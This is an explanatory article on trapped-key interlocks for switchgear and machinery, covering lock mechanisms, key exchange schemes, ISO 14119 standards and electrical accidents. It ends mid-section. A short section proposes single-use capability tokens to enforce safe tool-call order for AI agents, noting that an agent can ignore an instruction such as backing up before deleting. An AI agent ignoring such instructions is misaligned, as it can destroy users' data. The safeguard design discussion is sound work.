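# Trapped-key interlocks, and whether single-use tokens can do the same job for AI agents

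## What a trapped-key interlock is

A trapped-key interlock is a system of locks and keys that makes people do dangerous work in a safe order. One lock releases its key only when a piece of equipment is safe, and the next step of the job needs that key. Electricity companies fit these interlocks to switchgear, the cabinets of switches that control and distribute electrical power, and factories fit them around machines that people sometimes have to enter.

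Without an interlock, someone can open a cabinet that is still live, for example because they switched off the one next to it. Or a worker can switch off the right machine and climb in to clear a blockage, and a colleague at the control panel who cannot see them can start it again. Switchgear also carries a risk of fire and of arc flash, the blast of heat and light when current jumps through air. Castell (2022), a British manufacturer of trapped-key interlocks, says they are meant to keep staff out of dangerous areas until the switchgear is in a safe state. Written rules and warning signs serve the same purpose, but they work only while everybody remembers them.

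Switchgear contains two kinds of switch, circuit breakers and isolators. A circuit breaker can interrupt current under load or fault, so it can cut off a running motor or a short circuit. An isolator, also called a disconnector, when open, separates equipment from its supply so that people can work on it. Many isolators cannot safely break a heavy current, and opening one under load may draw an arc across its contacts. The operator therefore usually opens the breaker first and the isolator second, then earths the dead conductors by connecting them to the ground. Earthing drains leftover charge and, if somebody restores the supply by mistake, gives the current a path to earth that does not run through the worker.

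An interlock is a device that stops a machine from doing something hazardous under stated conditions, usually for as long as a guard (a door, fence or cover) is not closed. That is roughly the definition in *Safety of machinery* (ISO 14119, 2024), the International Organization for Standardization's standard on interlocked guards. On most interlocked guards, a switch senses the door, and opening the door while the machine runs sends a stop command. With a trapped-key system, the door cannot open until somebody has stopped the machine.

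### One switch, one gate, one key

The smallest useful system has a single key. ISO's technical specification on trapped-key devices, *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TS 19837, 2018), describes it in six stages. A machine stands behind a fence with one gate, and a key-operated switch on the control panel turns the machine on and off. The gate has an access lock, which opens only with the right key and holds that key while the gate is open. An actuator, a metal tongue on the gate, sits inside the lock when the gate is shut. The same key fits both the switch and the lock.

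1. The machine is running. The key sits in the switch, the electrical contacts are closed, and the access lock grips the tongue, so the gate will not open.
2. The operator turns the key in the switch. The contacts open, which gives the machine its stop command, and the key can now come out.
3. The operator takes the key out and walks to the gate. Without the key the contacts cannot close again. During the walk the machine is off and the gate is still locked.
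4. The operator puts the key into the access lock. The gate stays locked, and the operator could still pull the key out and walk back.
5. The operator turns the key, and the lock lets go of the tongue. The gate is unlocked but shut, and turning the key back would lock it again.
6. The operator opens the gate. The tongue leaves the lock, and its absence traps the key, which nobody can now turn or remove.

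To restart the machine, the operator reverses the steps. They shut the gate so that the tongue re-enters the lock, turn the key to lock the gate, remove the key, carry it to the switch, insert it and turn it.

The machine runs only if the key is in the switch, and the gate opens only if the key is in the access lock. One key cannot be in both places, so the machine cannot run while the gate is open. The system doesn't have to detect the worker, and the gate needs no cable to the control panel, because a person carries the key between them. ISO describes the two devices as physically separate and linked by the transfer of the key.

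The lack of wiring is a large part of the commercial case. Sentric, the group that now owns Castell, recommends the locks for hot, dirty and wet sites where sensors and field cabling fare badly, in *The benefits of TKI and where it wins* ("TKI" is trapped-key interlocking). ISO is a little more cautious, and its 2024 standard has a separate clause on how dust affects these devices.

If there are several machines, each needs its own key. ISO requires coding, meaning that a key fits only the devices it belongs to. For example, the key that shuts down machine 2 and opens its fence doesn't work at machine 1. Without coding, an operator could stop one machine and then enter the fence around another that is still running.

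The single-key system has a gap because the key is trapped only while the gate is open, whether or not someone is inside. If a worker walks in to reach the far side of the machine, a colleague who finds the gate open could shut it, turn the key, take it back to the panel and restart production, even though every lock has worked as designed. Where a fence encloses a space large enough for a whole body, designers therefore add a personnel key, which a worker takes into the danger area so that nobody can restart the equipment. The access lock releases this key to the worker and holds the key needed for the switch until the personnel key is returned.

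### The three parts of a larger system

ISO divides any trapped-key system into three sub-functions. Isolation control achieves and maintains the safe state. In the example, the key-operated switch does this. Other systems may use a lock that bolts an isolator open or a valve shut. Isolation control may cut the power directly or act through a control circuit. Access control, which is the gate lock in the example, governs entry to the dangerous space or to a hazardous mode of the machine.

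Intermediate transfer moves keys from isolation to access under conditions the designer sets. In the example, it is just the walk from panel to gate. In a larger plant, it may be a key exchange box, which releases one set of keys only while another set is inserted and held. The box can allow one isolation to open several gates, or require several isolations before one gate can be opened. Intermediate transfer may also use a timer that holds a key until a machine has had time to run down. The final draft of ISO's 2024 standard renames "isolation control" to "energy control" but keeps the idea the same.

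When a system has more than a few locks, nobody can remember the whole arrangement, so the designer draws a key transfer plan that shows every lock, every key and the order in which the keys move.

The same parts can protect equipment as well as people. Castell gives the example of two incoming supplies that must never feed the same busbar (a shared conductor) at once. Modern data centres have many such arrangements. Sentric's *Product Spotlight* describes low-voltage boards in which several incoming circuit breakers, outgoing feeders and couplers between busbars have to operate together. In the simplest case, with two supplies and one busbar, one key is enough, because if each circuit breaker needs the key to close, only one can be closed at a time.

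### Four guarantees

The protection from a trapped-key interlock rests on four separate guarantees, each of which can fail while the other three hold. People who work with these systems tend to talk about the guarantees as one, saying that if the key is out, it is safe.

The *state* guarantee is that the equipment is held safe for as long as the key is out of its switch. *Order* means that no step can happen before the previous one, so the gate cannot open until the key has come from the switch. *Count* means that the number of keys never changes, since locks can hold and release keys but cannot make new ones or use them up. *Return* means that the equipment cannot restart until the keys are back, and in the example they cannot be returned until the gate is shut.

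Each of these properties helps keep the machine off while the gate is open. If the gate is open, the key must be in the access lock (order). There is no second key, so the switch is empty (count), and an empty switch keeps the machine off (state). The machine stays off because the access lock keeps the key for as long as the gate is open and, if there is a personnel key, for as long as the worker has it (return).

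Each of the four can fail separately. State would fail if the switch released its key while a heavy flywheel was still turning, because an operator who followed every remaining step correctly would still reach a moving machine. Order would fail if a second lock on the gate accepted some other key, because people could then enter without turning off the switch. Count would fail if a supervisor kept a spare key in a drawer, because the machine could then run with the gate open and no lock broken. Return fails when the colleague shuts the gate on a worker, because the key goes back although the reason for taking it remains.

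The third of these failures is the most tempting, because losing the only key stops production until somebody finds it. Sentric, a manufacturer, says workers cannot circumvent or cut short the process, but this is true only if the four guarantees hold. ISO's 2024 standard has a chapter on reducing the motivation to defeat interlocks. Its final draft includes uncontrolled spare and master keys among the readily available objects people use to defeat them, alongside screws, coins and adhesive tape.

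### History and standards

The idea came from the railways. According to Sentric's *Our History*, the French inventor Paul Bouré created his "engagement locks" in 1893 to make train traffic safe. The French firm Trayvou was making interlocking devices for railways and industry by 1895, and Bouré won a gold award at the Paris exposition of 1900. The Englishman James Harry Castell designed a system in 1922 to protect people during the electrification of London. In the United States, R. L. Kirk filed a patent for a "Safety Interlock for Electrical and Mechanical Equipment and Systems" in 1931, and manufacture began in Greensburg, Pennsylvania, the next year. Engineers still use "Castell key" or "Kirk key" for the whole class. Sentric owns the brands that descend from all three men, so its claims to a world first deserve some caution, especially since railway engineers had been interlocking the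 levers for points and signals for decades before Bouré.

ISO published its specification on trapped-key devices, ISO/TS 19837, only in 2018, as a companion to ISO 14119. The third edition of ISO 14119, published in September 2024, absorbed the specification as Annex K, and ISO/TS 19837 ceased to be current as a separate document on 6 December of that year. Annex K is normative, so a manufacturer who claims to follow the standard has to follow the annex too. The new edition also gives trapped-key devices their own type, Type 5. Types 1 to 4 are position switches, which differ in whether they sense the guard by contact and whether the actuator has a code.

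The European standards bodies adopted the text unaltered as EN ISO 14119:2025. In June 2026 an amendment, A11, changed the legal position in Europe again. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the British edition, includes the amendment. A table in the amended standard matches its clauses to the essential requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive. It lists Annex K against three of those requirements, one of which concerns people trapped inside a machine.

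The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 7 September 2026, lists the standard together with amendment A11 as a harmonised standard. A manufacturer who builds to a listed standard may presume that the machine meets the directive on the points the standard covers. So A11 is in force, and trapped-key devices now have an explicit place in EU machinery law.

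The listing will lapse on 20 January 2027, however, when the directive and the Commission's list end and a new Machinery Regulation takes over. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, a consultancy's running account of the changeover, reported in October 2026 that the Commission expected to publish a first list under the regulation before the end of the year. That list should carry over the vast majority of the present standards, with restrictions where a standard does not cover a new requirement. ISO 14119 will very probably be on it, but it is harder to guess whether it will have a restriction.

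### From keys to tokens

An AI agent is an AI model that acts by sending requests to software. These requests are called tool calls, and they can do things like read a file, make a payment or delete a database. Some tool calls also have a safe order. An agent should back up a database before deleting it, for instance, but an instruction to do so can be ignored, like a warning sign on a fence. The nearest software equivalent of a key is a capability token, a piece of data that cannot be forged and lets its holder perform one named action. The backup tool could issue a token when the backup was complete, and the delete tool could require that token and use it up. In principle, this works like the switch and the gate, but much of what the key does depends on its being a physical object. It is in one place at a time, a lock can hold it, and the switch's contacts stay open while it is away. A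 string of data has none of these properties unless somebody builds them in. Can a token replace the key, and for which of the four guarantees?

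## How a lock releases its key only when the equipment is safe

The guarantee that the equipment is in a safe state depends on the first lock in the sequence, which is on the isolator or circuit breaker. *Key Interlock Operation* (2019), a white paper from the American manufacturer Kirk Key Interlock Company, describes the lock's four main parts: a cylinder that takes the key, a housing that fixes the lock to the equipment, a sliding bolt, and a cam that pushes the bolt when the key turns. The bolt normally travels three-quarters of an inch (about 19 mm).

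An interlock cylinder normally releases its key at only one position of the bolt, whereas an ordinary lock may release it whether the bolt is in or out. On an isolator, the designer chooses the position in which the bolt is fully extended.

### Cam and bolt

The isolator's handle turns a shaft that carries a piece of metal with a recess in one side. The bolt points at this piece. While the isolator is closed, the bolt faces solid metal. If the operator tries to turn the key, the cam pushes the bolt against the metal, and the key stops before it reaches the angle at which the cylinder releases it. When the operator moves the handle to "open", the recess lines up with the bolt. The key can then turn all the way, the cam drives the bolt into the recess, and the key comes out.

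While the key is out, the bolt stays in the recess and the handle cannot move. Only the cam can pull the bolt back, and it turns only with the right key. To close the isolator, somebody has to return the key and turn it. Once the bolt has withdrawn, the cylinder traps the key again.

Turning the key therefore releases it, which is evidence that the isolator is open, and bolts the isolator open for as long as the key is out of the lock. An indicator lamp can show that the isolator is open, but it doesn't stop someone from closing the isolator a second after the worker has looked.

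The position of the recess determines which state of the device a free key indicates. Kirk marks a lock L-O if the key comes out with the device locked open, and L-C if it comes out with the device locked closed. An L-O lock might suit a cooling-water valve that has to stay open during a job. A third type, L-O-C, has recesses on two opposite sides, so the key comes out in either position. A free key from an L-O-C lock shows that the device cannot move, but not whether it is open or closed. According to Kirk, most circuit breakers need only the L-O type.

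The key on a circuit breaker usually does not switch the breaker on or off. The instructions for one breaker, reproduced on ManualsHive, tell the operator to press the OFF button and then rotate the key 90 degrees to remove it. The key cannot turn this breaker off, and it will not come out while the breaker is closed. This makes sense because a breaker also has to trip by itself on a fault, whoever has the key.

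### Acting on the isolator, or on a circuit

ISO uses the term power interlocking when the lock acts directly on the switch that carries the machine's supply. The usual form is a bolt lock on a switch-disconnector, a switch that also meets the requirements for an isolator when it is open. ISO's sequence includes a stage after the operator opens the switch but before they turn the key, when the supply is off but anybody could push the handle back. Turning the key moves the bolt into place, which holds the switch open.

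Control interlocking is less direct. The key turns a small switch in a control circuit, which operates the contactors that feed the motor. A contactor is a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed and a spring opens when the magnet loses its current. In ISO's example, the key-operated switch connects to a logic unit that controls two contactors. Turning the key makes the logic unit cut the current to both magnets, so the springs open the contactors and the motor loses power.

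In this arrangement, the key is direct evidence only of the small switch's state, from which the state of the contactors must be inferred. Too heavy a current can weld a contactor's contacts together so that the spring cannot part them. A second contactor is therefore wired in series with the first, so that either one can break the circuit. But if one welds unnoticed, the machine goes on working normally, and the worker depends on the other contactor alone to cut power to the motor.

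Because the control is indirect, ISO says designers normally add monitoring. Typically, each contactor has a small auxiliary contact that moves with the main ones, and the logic unit prevents a restart unless both contactors have opened. In ISO's category 3, no single fault disables the protection, but undetected faults can add up until it fails. In the stricter category 4, the system has to detect faults in time to prevent that.

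Monitoring of this sort blocks the next start, but it doesn't keep the key in a plain key-operated switch. If both contactors had welded, the operator could still take the key away while the motor ran. They would probably hear the motor, but a heater or a high-voltage test rig may make no sound. For such equipment, it makes sense to keep the key trapped until a signal comes back from the power side.

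### Solenoid, timed and stopped-motion release

A solenoid is a coil that moves a metal pin when current flows through it. In a solenoid release unit, the pin stops the key from turning until an outside electrical signal arrives. According to *Trapped Key Interlocks Could Advance Machine Safety*, an Industrial Equipment News article by a Kirk executive, electromechanical locks of this kind suit equipment that is too far from the next device in the sequence for a bolt to reach.

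Kirk Key Interlock Company's *The Application of Solenoid Key Release Units* uses a circuit breaker as its example. When the breaker is open, the circuit energises the solenoid so the operator can remove the key. Removing the key flips an auxiliary switch in the release unit, which disables the breaker's closing circuit. Castell's *KSUPS* does a similar job on an uninterruptible power supply, the battery-backed unit that keeps computers running through a power cut. The key turns only when the supply is in bypass, with power reaching the load by a route around the unit. Technicians can then open the unit for maintenance.

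The solenoid responds only to the voltage at its own terminals. That voltage shows that the breaker is open, or that the power supply is in bypass, only if the wiring and the contact at the far end are working correctly. If a wire breaks, the key stays trapped, which causes a delay but hurts nobody. A wiring mistake that puts a permanent voltage on the line is worse, because people can then remove the key whether or not the equipment is safe.

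The solenoid also plays no part once the key is out. According to Rockwell Automation's *Trapped Key Interlock Switches*, the signal need only be present while somebody is removing the key, so the lock checks the state once. In Kirk's example, the auxiliary switch then keeps the breaker from closing. If an installer wired up the solenoid but forgot the auxiliary switch, the key would prove only that the breaker had been open when the key was removed, and anyone could close the breaker afterwards.

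Some equipment stays dangerous after its power is switched off. A fan coasts, and a capacitor bank (a set of components that store electric charge) may hold a lethal charge for minutes. One remedy is a timed release. In Kirk's version, the operator brings a key from the switch, inserts it in the timing unit and turns it to start the clock. When the delay has passed, a solenoid lets the operator turn a second key, which opens the guard. The timing unit keeps the first key until the operator returns the second. If the operator pulls the first key out early, the clock resets and the full delay must run again.

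A timed release measures only elapsed time, so the equipment is presumed safe based on how long it took to run down when someone last measured it. The installer sets the delay on the delayed isolator in *Trapped Key Switches*, a catalogue from Rockwell's Allen-Bradley brand, with a potentiometer (a small adjustable resistor). The delay stays the same when a heavier rotor is fitted or a brake wears, even though the equipment then takes longer to stop. For capacitors, the delay is long enough only if the resistor that drains them is intact. If that resistor has burnt out, the key comes free on schedule while the capacitors are still charged.

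Large machines can take 15 to 30 minutes to come to rest, according to Chemical Engineering's *Motion-sensing product safeguards rotating machinery*, and the time may vary from one stop to the next. A fixed delay has to cover the longest stop, so operators wait longer than necessary after shorter ones. Stopped-motion release avoids this by detecting whether the motor is turning. A motor that coasts with its power off generates a small voltage, called back-EMF (electromotive force), which falls to zero as the motor stops. Kirk Key Interlock Company's *BEMF Motion Sensing Interlock* (2019) uses this voltage to detect motion in motors of up to 600 volts. The operator turns the key to OFF. When the unit detects no movement, a green light comes on, and the operator presses a button to free the key.

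A reading of zero volts doesn't prove that a motor has stopped, because a broken wire also gives zero volts. *Apparatus and method for monitoring a motor* (Ingleby-Oddy, 2004), a patent application that Castell filed, describes a device that can tell the two apart. It measures two of the motor's windings against a third, on separate channels, and each channel checks that its signal lies between an upper and a lower threshold. The second signal must enter its range within two seconds of the first, and the device then waits another two to four seconds before it treats the motor as stopped. It also applies a known voltage to the third winding, which offsets the signals unless a wire has come off. The relays that free the key feed their positions back to the electronics, so the device can also detect a stuck relay.

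Kirk's unit also detects broken wires, but the voltage from a DC motor as it runs down triggers the same fault. Kirk therefore tells installers to set the unit to clear that fault automatically on these motors, so a wire that comes loose intermittently leaves no stored fault for a technician to find.

Even a correct reading shows only whether the motor is turning. If the belt between a motor and a fan snaps, the motor can stop while the fan is still turning. Sentric also makes a unit with two motion sensors for machines of 600 volts or more, and Sentric Safety Group's *Type BEMF and MSI Interlock* specifies that both must detect zero movement before the key is released. Sensors aimed at the fan itself would detect that it was still turning after the belt broke.

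### How often the lock itself fails

Manufacturers publish failure rates for these devices. Rockwell Automation's switchgear adaptor is a lock that isolates the power when somebody turns and removes the key. The company gives its probability of dangerous failure as 1.00E-7 per hour, or one in ten million. A dangerous failure is one that removes the protection, unlike a jam that only stops work. Rockwell also lists a proof-test interval of 20, which presumably means 20 years. Over 20 years of continuous use, or 175,200 hours, the chance of a dangerous failure is about 1.75%, or roughly one adaptor in 57.

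This risk is small, but not negligible on a site with hundreds of locks. The figure also looks like a rounded upper limit, so real failures may well be rarer. Rockwell certifies the adaptor up to performance level d, the second-highest of five reliability grades for safety controls, and 1.00E-7 is exactly the failure rate that separates level d from level e. For its back-EMF unit, Kirk instead publishes the number of operations after which a tenth of the units would have failed dangerously. That number is two million, which would take nearly 550 years to reach at ten operations a day.

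Such numbers cover the device but leave out most of what surrounds it. A complete system has several devices, and if a dangerous failure in any one of five adaptors were enough to expose somebody, the risk over 20 years would be about 8%. The isolator under the lock has its own failure rate. The figure also assumes that somebody maintains the equipment. EC&M's *A Matter of Safety Interlocks*, an article in an American electrical trade magazine, describes a different kind of door interlock, on a 4.16 kV cabinet, that had drifted out of alignment because nobody maintained the switchgear as its manufacturer recommended. The door opened before the equipment had fully disconnected from the live parts. Kirk asks for an inspection every six months, including a check that the keys come out only under the correct conditions.

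A published failure rate also doesn't account for a designer putting the lock on the wrong switch. The lock can work perfectly for 20 years and still release the key to a cabinet that a second supply keeps live.

### What a released key does not prove

A worker about to touch a conductor wants to know that it is dead, but a free key shows only that a handle was in a certain position or that a voltage had reached a solenoid. TSASK, the safety regulator of the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, addressed this difference in February 2026. *Trapped or captive key interlocking systems (ie. Kirk key systems)* (2026) first describes the key as removable only when the equipment is in a zero-energy state, then warns that these systems "DO NOT guarantee" that the equipment has reached that state. People usually describe the keys in the first way, but the warning is more accurate.

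The gap can begin inside the switch, when the lever is locked open but some of the contacts are still closed. In July 1999 an electrician died at a cement plant in Logandale, Nevada, while replacing a transformer. According to *Fatal Electrical Accident*, the Mine Safety and Health Administration's official report, he had opened the switch that fed the transformer some weeks earlier and padlocked its lever. The lever worked two sets of contacts, and dust and dirt had held the second set closed. He was unharmed at the time because he had also opened a circuit breaker upstream, but he had not locked the breaker. A week before the accident, the local utility cut the power for planned work, which opened all the plant's 4,160-volt breakers. When the power returned, he closed them, including this one. The cable was therefore live when he touched it, although the padlock was still on the switch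 lever.

Investigators blamed the dirty contacts, the poor lockout procedure and the electrician's failure to look through a window in the switch that showed the contacts. EC&M's *Switchgear Malfunction Results in an Electrician's Death* blames the design. It was written by an engineer whom the electrician's widow had hired as an expert for her case against the manufacturer. He had an interest in the outcome, but his tests reproduced the fault, intermittently, in two other switches of the type. The handle could reach the end of its travel and accept a padlock while a blade was still stuck. Neither account disputes that the handle was at "off" with the circuit still connected. There was no trapped key at Logandale, but a bolt lock that followed the handle would have released its key anyway.

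Stored energy is a separate gap because it remains even when the isolator has worked correctly. TSASK mentions capacitors and inductors, and its list of energy sources also includes hydraulic and pneumatic pressure, heat, chemicals and gravity. The batteries in an uninterruptible power supply stay charged when the supply is in bypass, and a press with its ram raised can crush someone even with the electricity off. A timed release covers only the stored energy that its designer anticipated.

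Equipment can also be live because of back-feed, where power reaches it from a second supply, often from the side everyone assumes is dead. In December 2022 an electrician with more than 20 years' experience nearly died this way at the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California. The US Department of Energy's *Electrocution Hazard* (2025) describes how he and a colleague opened a 12.47 kV breaker, saw the lights in the building go out and concluded that the switchgear was dead. A second breaker, elsewhere on the site, was still feeding the other side of the one they had opened. The colleague noticed that a label on the cabinet listed two sources and said so, but got no answer. The electrician tested for voltage at a 120-volt wall socket in the building and found none. He later reached into the cabinet and took hold of a live part, and another electrician dragged him out.

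A similar accident happened at the department's Kansas City Plant in 1998. Permanent cables joined the outgoing sides of two 13.8 kV switches so that either supply could feed the substation. When the electricians opened one switch, its outgoing side stayed live through the cables from the other. According to the Department of Energy's *Type B Accident Investigation Board Report* (1998), only four of the plant's 65 substations had such cables, and none of the four had a sign showing this. One of the electricians tested the three incoming conductors at the back of the cabinet and found no voltage. He did not test the outgoing side before he began cleaning the switch from the front with a paintbrush. The arc burned 15.5% of his body.

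Neither accident involved a trapped key, so they cannot show how often such keys mislead people, but they do show that a key scheme has to cover every supply. If the designer knows about both supplies, the cabinet door can require a key from each and will stay shut until both are off. If the designer works from a drawing that shows only one supply, the door will require only one key, which comes out when that supply is switched off. Someone could then open the door while the other supply is still live, and having the key might make them more confident that the cabinet is safe.

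A scheme that was correct when installed can also go wrong later, if somebody adds a supply or moves a cable without changing the locks. TSASK requires owners to check a new system against the installation as built before they energise it. They must then keep the electrical drawings up to date, with a history of every change, and review them at least every four months. A plant that does all this still relies on people to record what they changed.

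### Prove, test, prove

TSASK therefore allows nobody to rely on the key alone. Workers must treat the equipment as energised until they have confirmed that it is not, by a method it calls "Prove – Test – Prove". In the electrical trade this usually means trying the voltage tester on a source known to be live, testing the conductors to be touched, and then trying the tester on the live source again. The last step is needed because a tester that failed partway through would show no voltage on anything. Like the offset voltage in Castell's motor monitor, it guards against mistaking a broken instrument's zero reading for a safe machine.

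Where people test matters as much as how they test. A second check of the tester would have made no difference at SLAC or in Kansas City, because the socket and the incoming conductors really were dead. The test has to cover every part the worker may touch, which at an open switch means the conductors on both sides.

A test result can also go out of date. At Logandale, a voltage test would have shown zero when the electrician disconnected the old transformer, because the upstream breaker was open. He needed to test again when he came back. At SLAC, the crew did not test the cabinet when they returned from a morning break, and the Department of Energy concluded that a test at that point would by itself have revealed the second supply. *Lockout/Tagout Accident Investigation* (*Occupational Health & Safety*, 2014) describes a contractor in the American Midwest who agreed to clean a breaker compartment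 that was not on the original list. Other companies' locks and tags were on it, and he took them as a sign that it was safe. The breaker had been dead the evening before, but the plant had since put it back into service. He did not test it, and the arc burned his hand.

An interlock has an advantage over a test because its extended bolt keeps holding the handle, while a test shows the equipment's state at only one moment. But the bolt has no effect on a second supply that someone switches on later, so TSASK also requires physical protection after the test, such as grounding chains to earth high-voltage equipment.

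## How keys are exchanged to enforce an order

A free key is evidence about one switch or valve, and most jobs involve several. Designers link the switches and valves by exchange, in which a device traps one key and releases a different one in return.

Kirk Key Interlock Company's *Examples of Key Interlock Systems* gives a simple case. Some fuses sit behind a locked door, next to an isolator that cannot interrupt a load current, so the operator has to open the circuit breaker, then the isolator, then the door. The breaker's lock releases key 1 when the breaker is open. Putting key 1 into the lock on the isolator's handle frees the handle and traps the key. When the isolator is open, its second lock releases key 2, which fits the fuse door. The operator therefore cannot open the isolator before the breaker, or the door before the isolator.

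### Two isolators and three doors

A machine with several supplies and several doors usually needs a key exchange box. Kirk's basic version, the transfer block, is a set of lock cylinders in one housing, with no bolt connecting it to equipment. According to Rockwell Automation's *440T Exchange Unit*, an exchange box releases no outgoing key until every incoming key is inserted and turned. The incoming keys then stay trapped until every outgoing key is back.

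Suppose isolators A and B feed a machine behind doors 1, 2 and 3. Each isolator has its own lettered key, and each door has its own numbered key. The box takes in the two isolator keys and gives out the three door keys.

| Step | Key A | Key B | Key 1 | Keys 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine running | Isolator A, trapped | Isolator B, trapped | Box, trapped | Box, trapped |
| 1. Open isolator A, lock it open, take key A | Free | Isolator B, trapped | Box, trapped | Box, trapped |
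| 2. Put key A in the box | Box, removable | Isolator B, trapped | Box, trapped | Box, trapped |
| 3. Do the same with isolator B, then turn both keys in the box | Box, removable | Box, removable | Box, removable | Box, removable |
| 4. Take out key 1 | Box, trapped | Box, trapped | Free | Box, removable |
| 5. Unlock and open door 1 | Box, trapped | Box, trapped | Door 1, trapped | Box, removable |

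An operator who stops after step 2 still cannot open a door, because key A alone does not release a door key. From step 4, one missing door key traps both isolator keys. Allen-Bradley's *Illustrated Principles of Trapped Key Interlocking* shows this with two doors, where removing either door key prevents a restart. If one worker returns key 2 while a colleague still has door 1 open, the isolator keys stay trapped in the box.

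The guarantee is that while any door is open, both isolators are locked open. The proof is a chain of five links, here for door 1:

1. Door 1 is open, so its access lock holds key 1.
2. Key 1 is therefore missing from the box. *This assumes that only one key 1 exists.*
3. A door key is missing, so the box holds keys A and B.
4. Keys A and B are therefore not in the locks on the isolators. *This assumes that only one key A and only one key B exist.*
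5. Each isolator's lock is without its key, so its bolt holds the isolator open.

The same argument applies to doors 2 and 3, so the whole scheme depends on five keys with no copies. Metal parts enforce links 1, 3 and 5, and an engineer can inspect them. Links 2 and 4 depend on no duplicate existing, which no lock in the scheme can check. Kirk requires any key to work every lock of the same combination, whatever the year of manufacture, according to Kirk Key Interlock Company's *Selection and Application of Key Interlock Systems* (2019). A copy made ten years later would therefore work as well as the original. In software, the mechanical links are easy to imitate with checks in a gate, the code in front of a tool. It is harder to ensure that each key is the only one, because data is easy to copy.

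Sometimes the door keys are identical. Kirk's scheme book, a collection of worked layouts, includes such a system for an electrostatic precipitator, which uses high voltage to remove dust from flue gas. Link 2 then depends on the number of door keys. If there are ten door keys and the box has ten slots for them, a key in a door leaves at least one slot empty, so the box traps the incoming keys. With an eleventh key, all the slots could be full while a door was open.

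The precipitator uses several exchanges in sequence. The key from each breaker unlocks the handle of a transformer-rectifier, the unit that supplies the high voltage. A second lock releases another key only when the operator turns the handle to its earthed position. The exchange box must hold all of these second keys before it releases any door key, so nobody can open a door until every supply is off and earthed.

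A box can cover other kinds of energy too. ISO's example is a mixing machine with four guarded openings. Its box needs keys from the electrical isolators, a valve that shuts off the compressed air and empties the cylinders, a drain valve on the hydraulic accumulator (a vessel that stores fluid under pressure), and a pin that stops a heavy weight from falling.

### Three breakers and two keys

Keys can also prevent dangerous combinations of switch positions when no door is involved. Suppose a switchboard has two incoming supplies. Breaker A connects the first to one busbar, which feeds load M, and breaker B connects the second to another busbar, which feeds load N. A tie breaker between the busbars lets either supply feed both loads if the other fails.

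Closing all three breakers is dangerous because it joins the two supplies. Raghunath (2023), in *Key Interlocks in MV Switchgear*, a discussion on an engineers' forum, explains that this would exceed the switchgear's fault level, the current that would flow in a short circuit. With two supplies feeding the same fault, that current may be more than the breakers can interrupt. Two alternating supplies that are out of step would also drive a heavy current through each other.

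*How do key interlocks work?*, a support page from the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric, describes how to keep the supplies from being joined. All three breakers have the same lock, and there are only two keys. A breaker cannot close without a key in its lock, so at most two can be closed at once. Joining the supplies requires closing all three, which is impossible without a third key or a broken lock.

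With two breakers closed, the board can be in three states:

- Breakers A and B are closed and the tie is open. Each supply feeds its own load.
- Breaker A and the tie are closed and breaker B is open. Supply A feeds both loads.
- Breaker B and the tie are closed and breaker A is open. Supply B feeds both loads.

Operators can also leave more than one breaker open. Three breakers have eight possible combinations of open and closed, and the two keys prevent only the one in which all three are closed.

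Schneider Electric's *Key Interlock Systems* describes how to move load N from supply B to supply A. The table below numbers the two identical keys so that the reader can follow each one.

| Step | Key 1 | Key 2 | Load N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Breaker A, trapped | Breaker B, trapped | Fed from B |
| 1. Open breaker B | Breaker A, trapped | Breaker B, removable | No supply |
| 2. Lock breaker B open and take out its key | Breaker A, trapped | Free | No supply |
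| 3. Put the key in the tie breaker's lock and turn it | Breaker A, trapped | Tie breaker | No supply |
| 4. Close the tie breaker | Breaker A, trapped | Tie breaker, trapped | Fed from A |

Load N has no power while the operator frees the key, walks to the tie breaker and closes it. Moving the load back causes another interruption, because the tie has to open before its key can return to breaker B. The scheme cannot avoid these interruptions, because an uninterrupted transfer would need all three breakers closed for a moment, which the keys prevent. GE's *Automatic Transfer (Throwover) Equipment* lists a "closed transition" of this kind as an option on GE's automatic transfer equipment. It joins the supplies momentarily, and may need a relay to check that they are in step. A two-key board rules out that option, but it is easy to prove that all three breakers can't be closed at once, because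 there are only two keys.

The same counting works for other numbers. Castell's *Energy Industry Application Note* (2020) uses three locks and two keys on three incoming supplies, so that at most two can feed the board at once.

### Four supplies, three ties and four keys

With four supplies, limiting the number of keys is not enough. Kirk's white paper describes a switchboard with main breakers A, B, C and D in a row, each feeding its own busbar. Tie breaker E joins the busbars of A and B, F joins those of B and C, and G joins those of C and D. Normally the four mains are closed and the ties are open.

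Each main breaker has its own key, which Kirk labels A1, B1, C1 and D1. The ties have "apartment" locks, which accept either of two different keys but only one at a time. E takes A1 or B1, F takes B1 or C1, and G takes C1 or D1. According to Kirk, the scheme needs "four keys, and only four keys". If all seven breakers had the same lock and the four keys were identical, an operator could join the first two supplies, because main A, main B and the tie between them need only three keys.

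With mains A and B closed, their locks hold A1 and B1, and no other key can close tie E. Supplies further apart can't be joined either. To join A and C with main B open, an operator would have to close both E and F, but A1 and C1 are in the closed mains, so only B1 is left for the two ties. In general, any stretch of busbar between two closed mains has one more tie than there are keys left to close them.

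The keys prevent only the combinations in which two or more supplies are joined. Seven breakers have 128 combinations of open and closed, of which the keys exclude 46 and leave the other 82 available. For example, supply D can feed the whole board if A1 goes into E, B1 into F and C1 into G. National Grid's *Substation Interlocking Schemes* (2018), a specification for equipment connected to the high-voltage network in England and Wales, specifies that schemes should allow as much operational flexibility as is reasonably practicable and should not impose fixed sequences unnecessarily.

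A fuller version of the scheme adds nine rear doors. Three transfer blocks each take the keys of two neighbouring mains and release the keys for three doors. To open the first three doors, an operator locks mains A and B open and puts keys A1 and B1 into the block.

This also prevents back-feed through the ties. With A1 and B1 trapped in the block, only C1 and D1 are left. To feed the second busbar from supply C, an operator would need C1 in both main C and tie F. To feed it from supply D, the operator would need D1 in main D and C1 in both F and G. Neither is possible, because C1 can only be in one lock at a time. Opening the doors therefore traps the keys that a back-feed would need. The scheme does not cover the incoming side of each main breaker, which stays live when the breaker is open. A door that gave access to those terminals would need another key from a switch further upstream.

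### A key that comes out when a breaker is closed

In all these schemes, a key from a breaker means that the breaker is open, but in the maintenance bypass of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a key from the bypass breaker means that it is closed. To take the UPS out of service without interrupting power to the computers it feeds, technicians have to close the bypass breaker before they disconnect the UPS.

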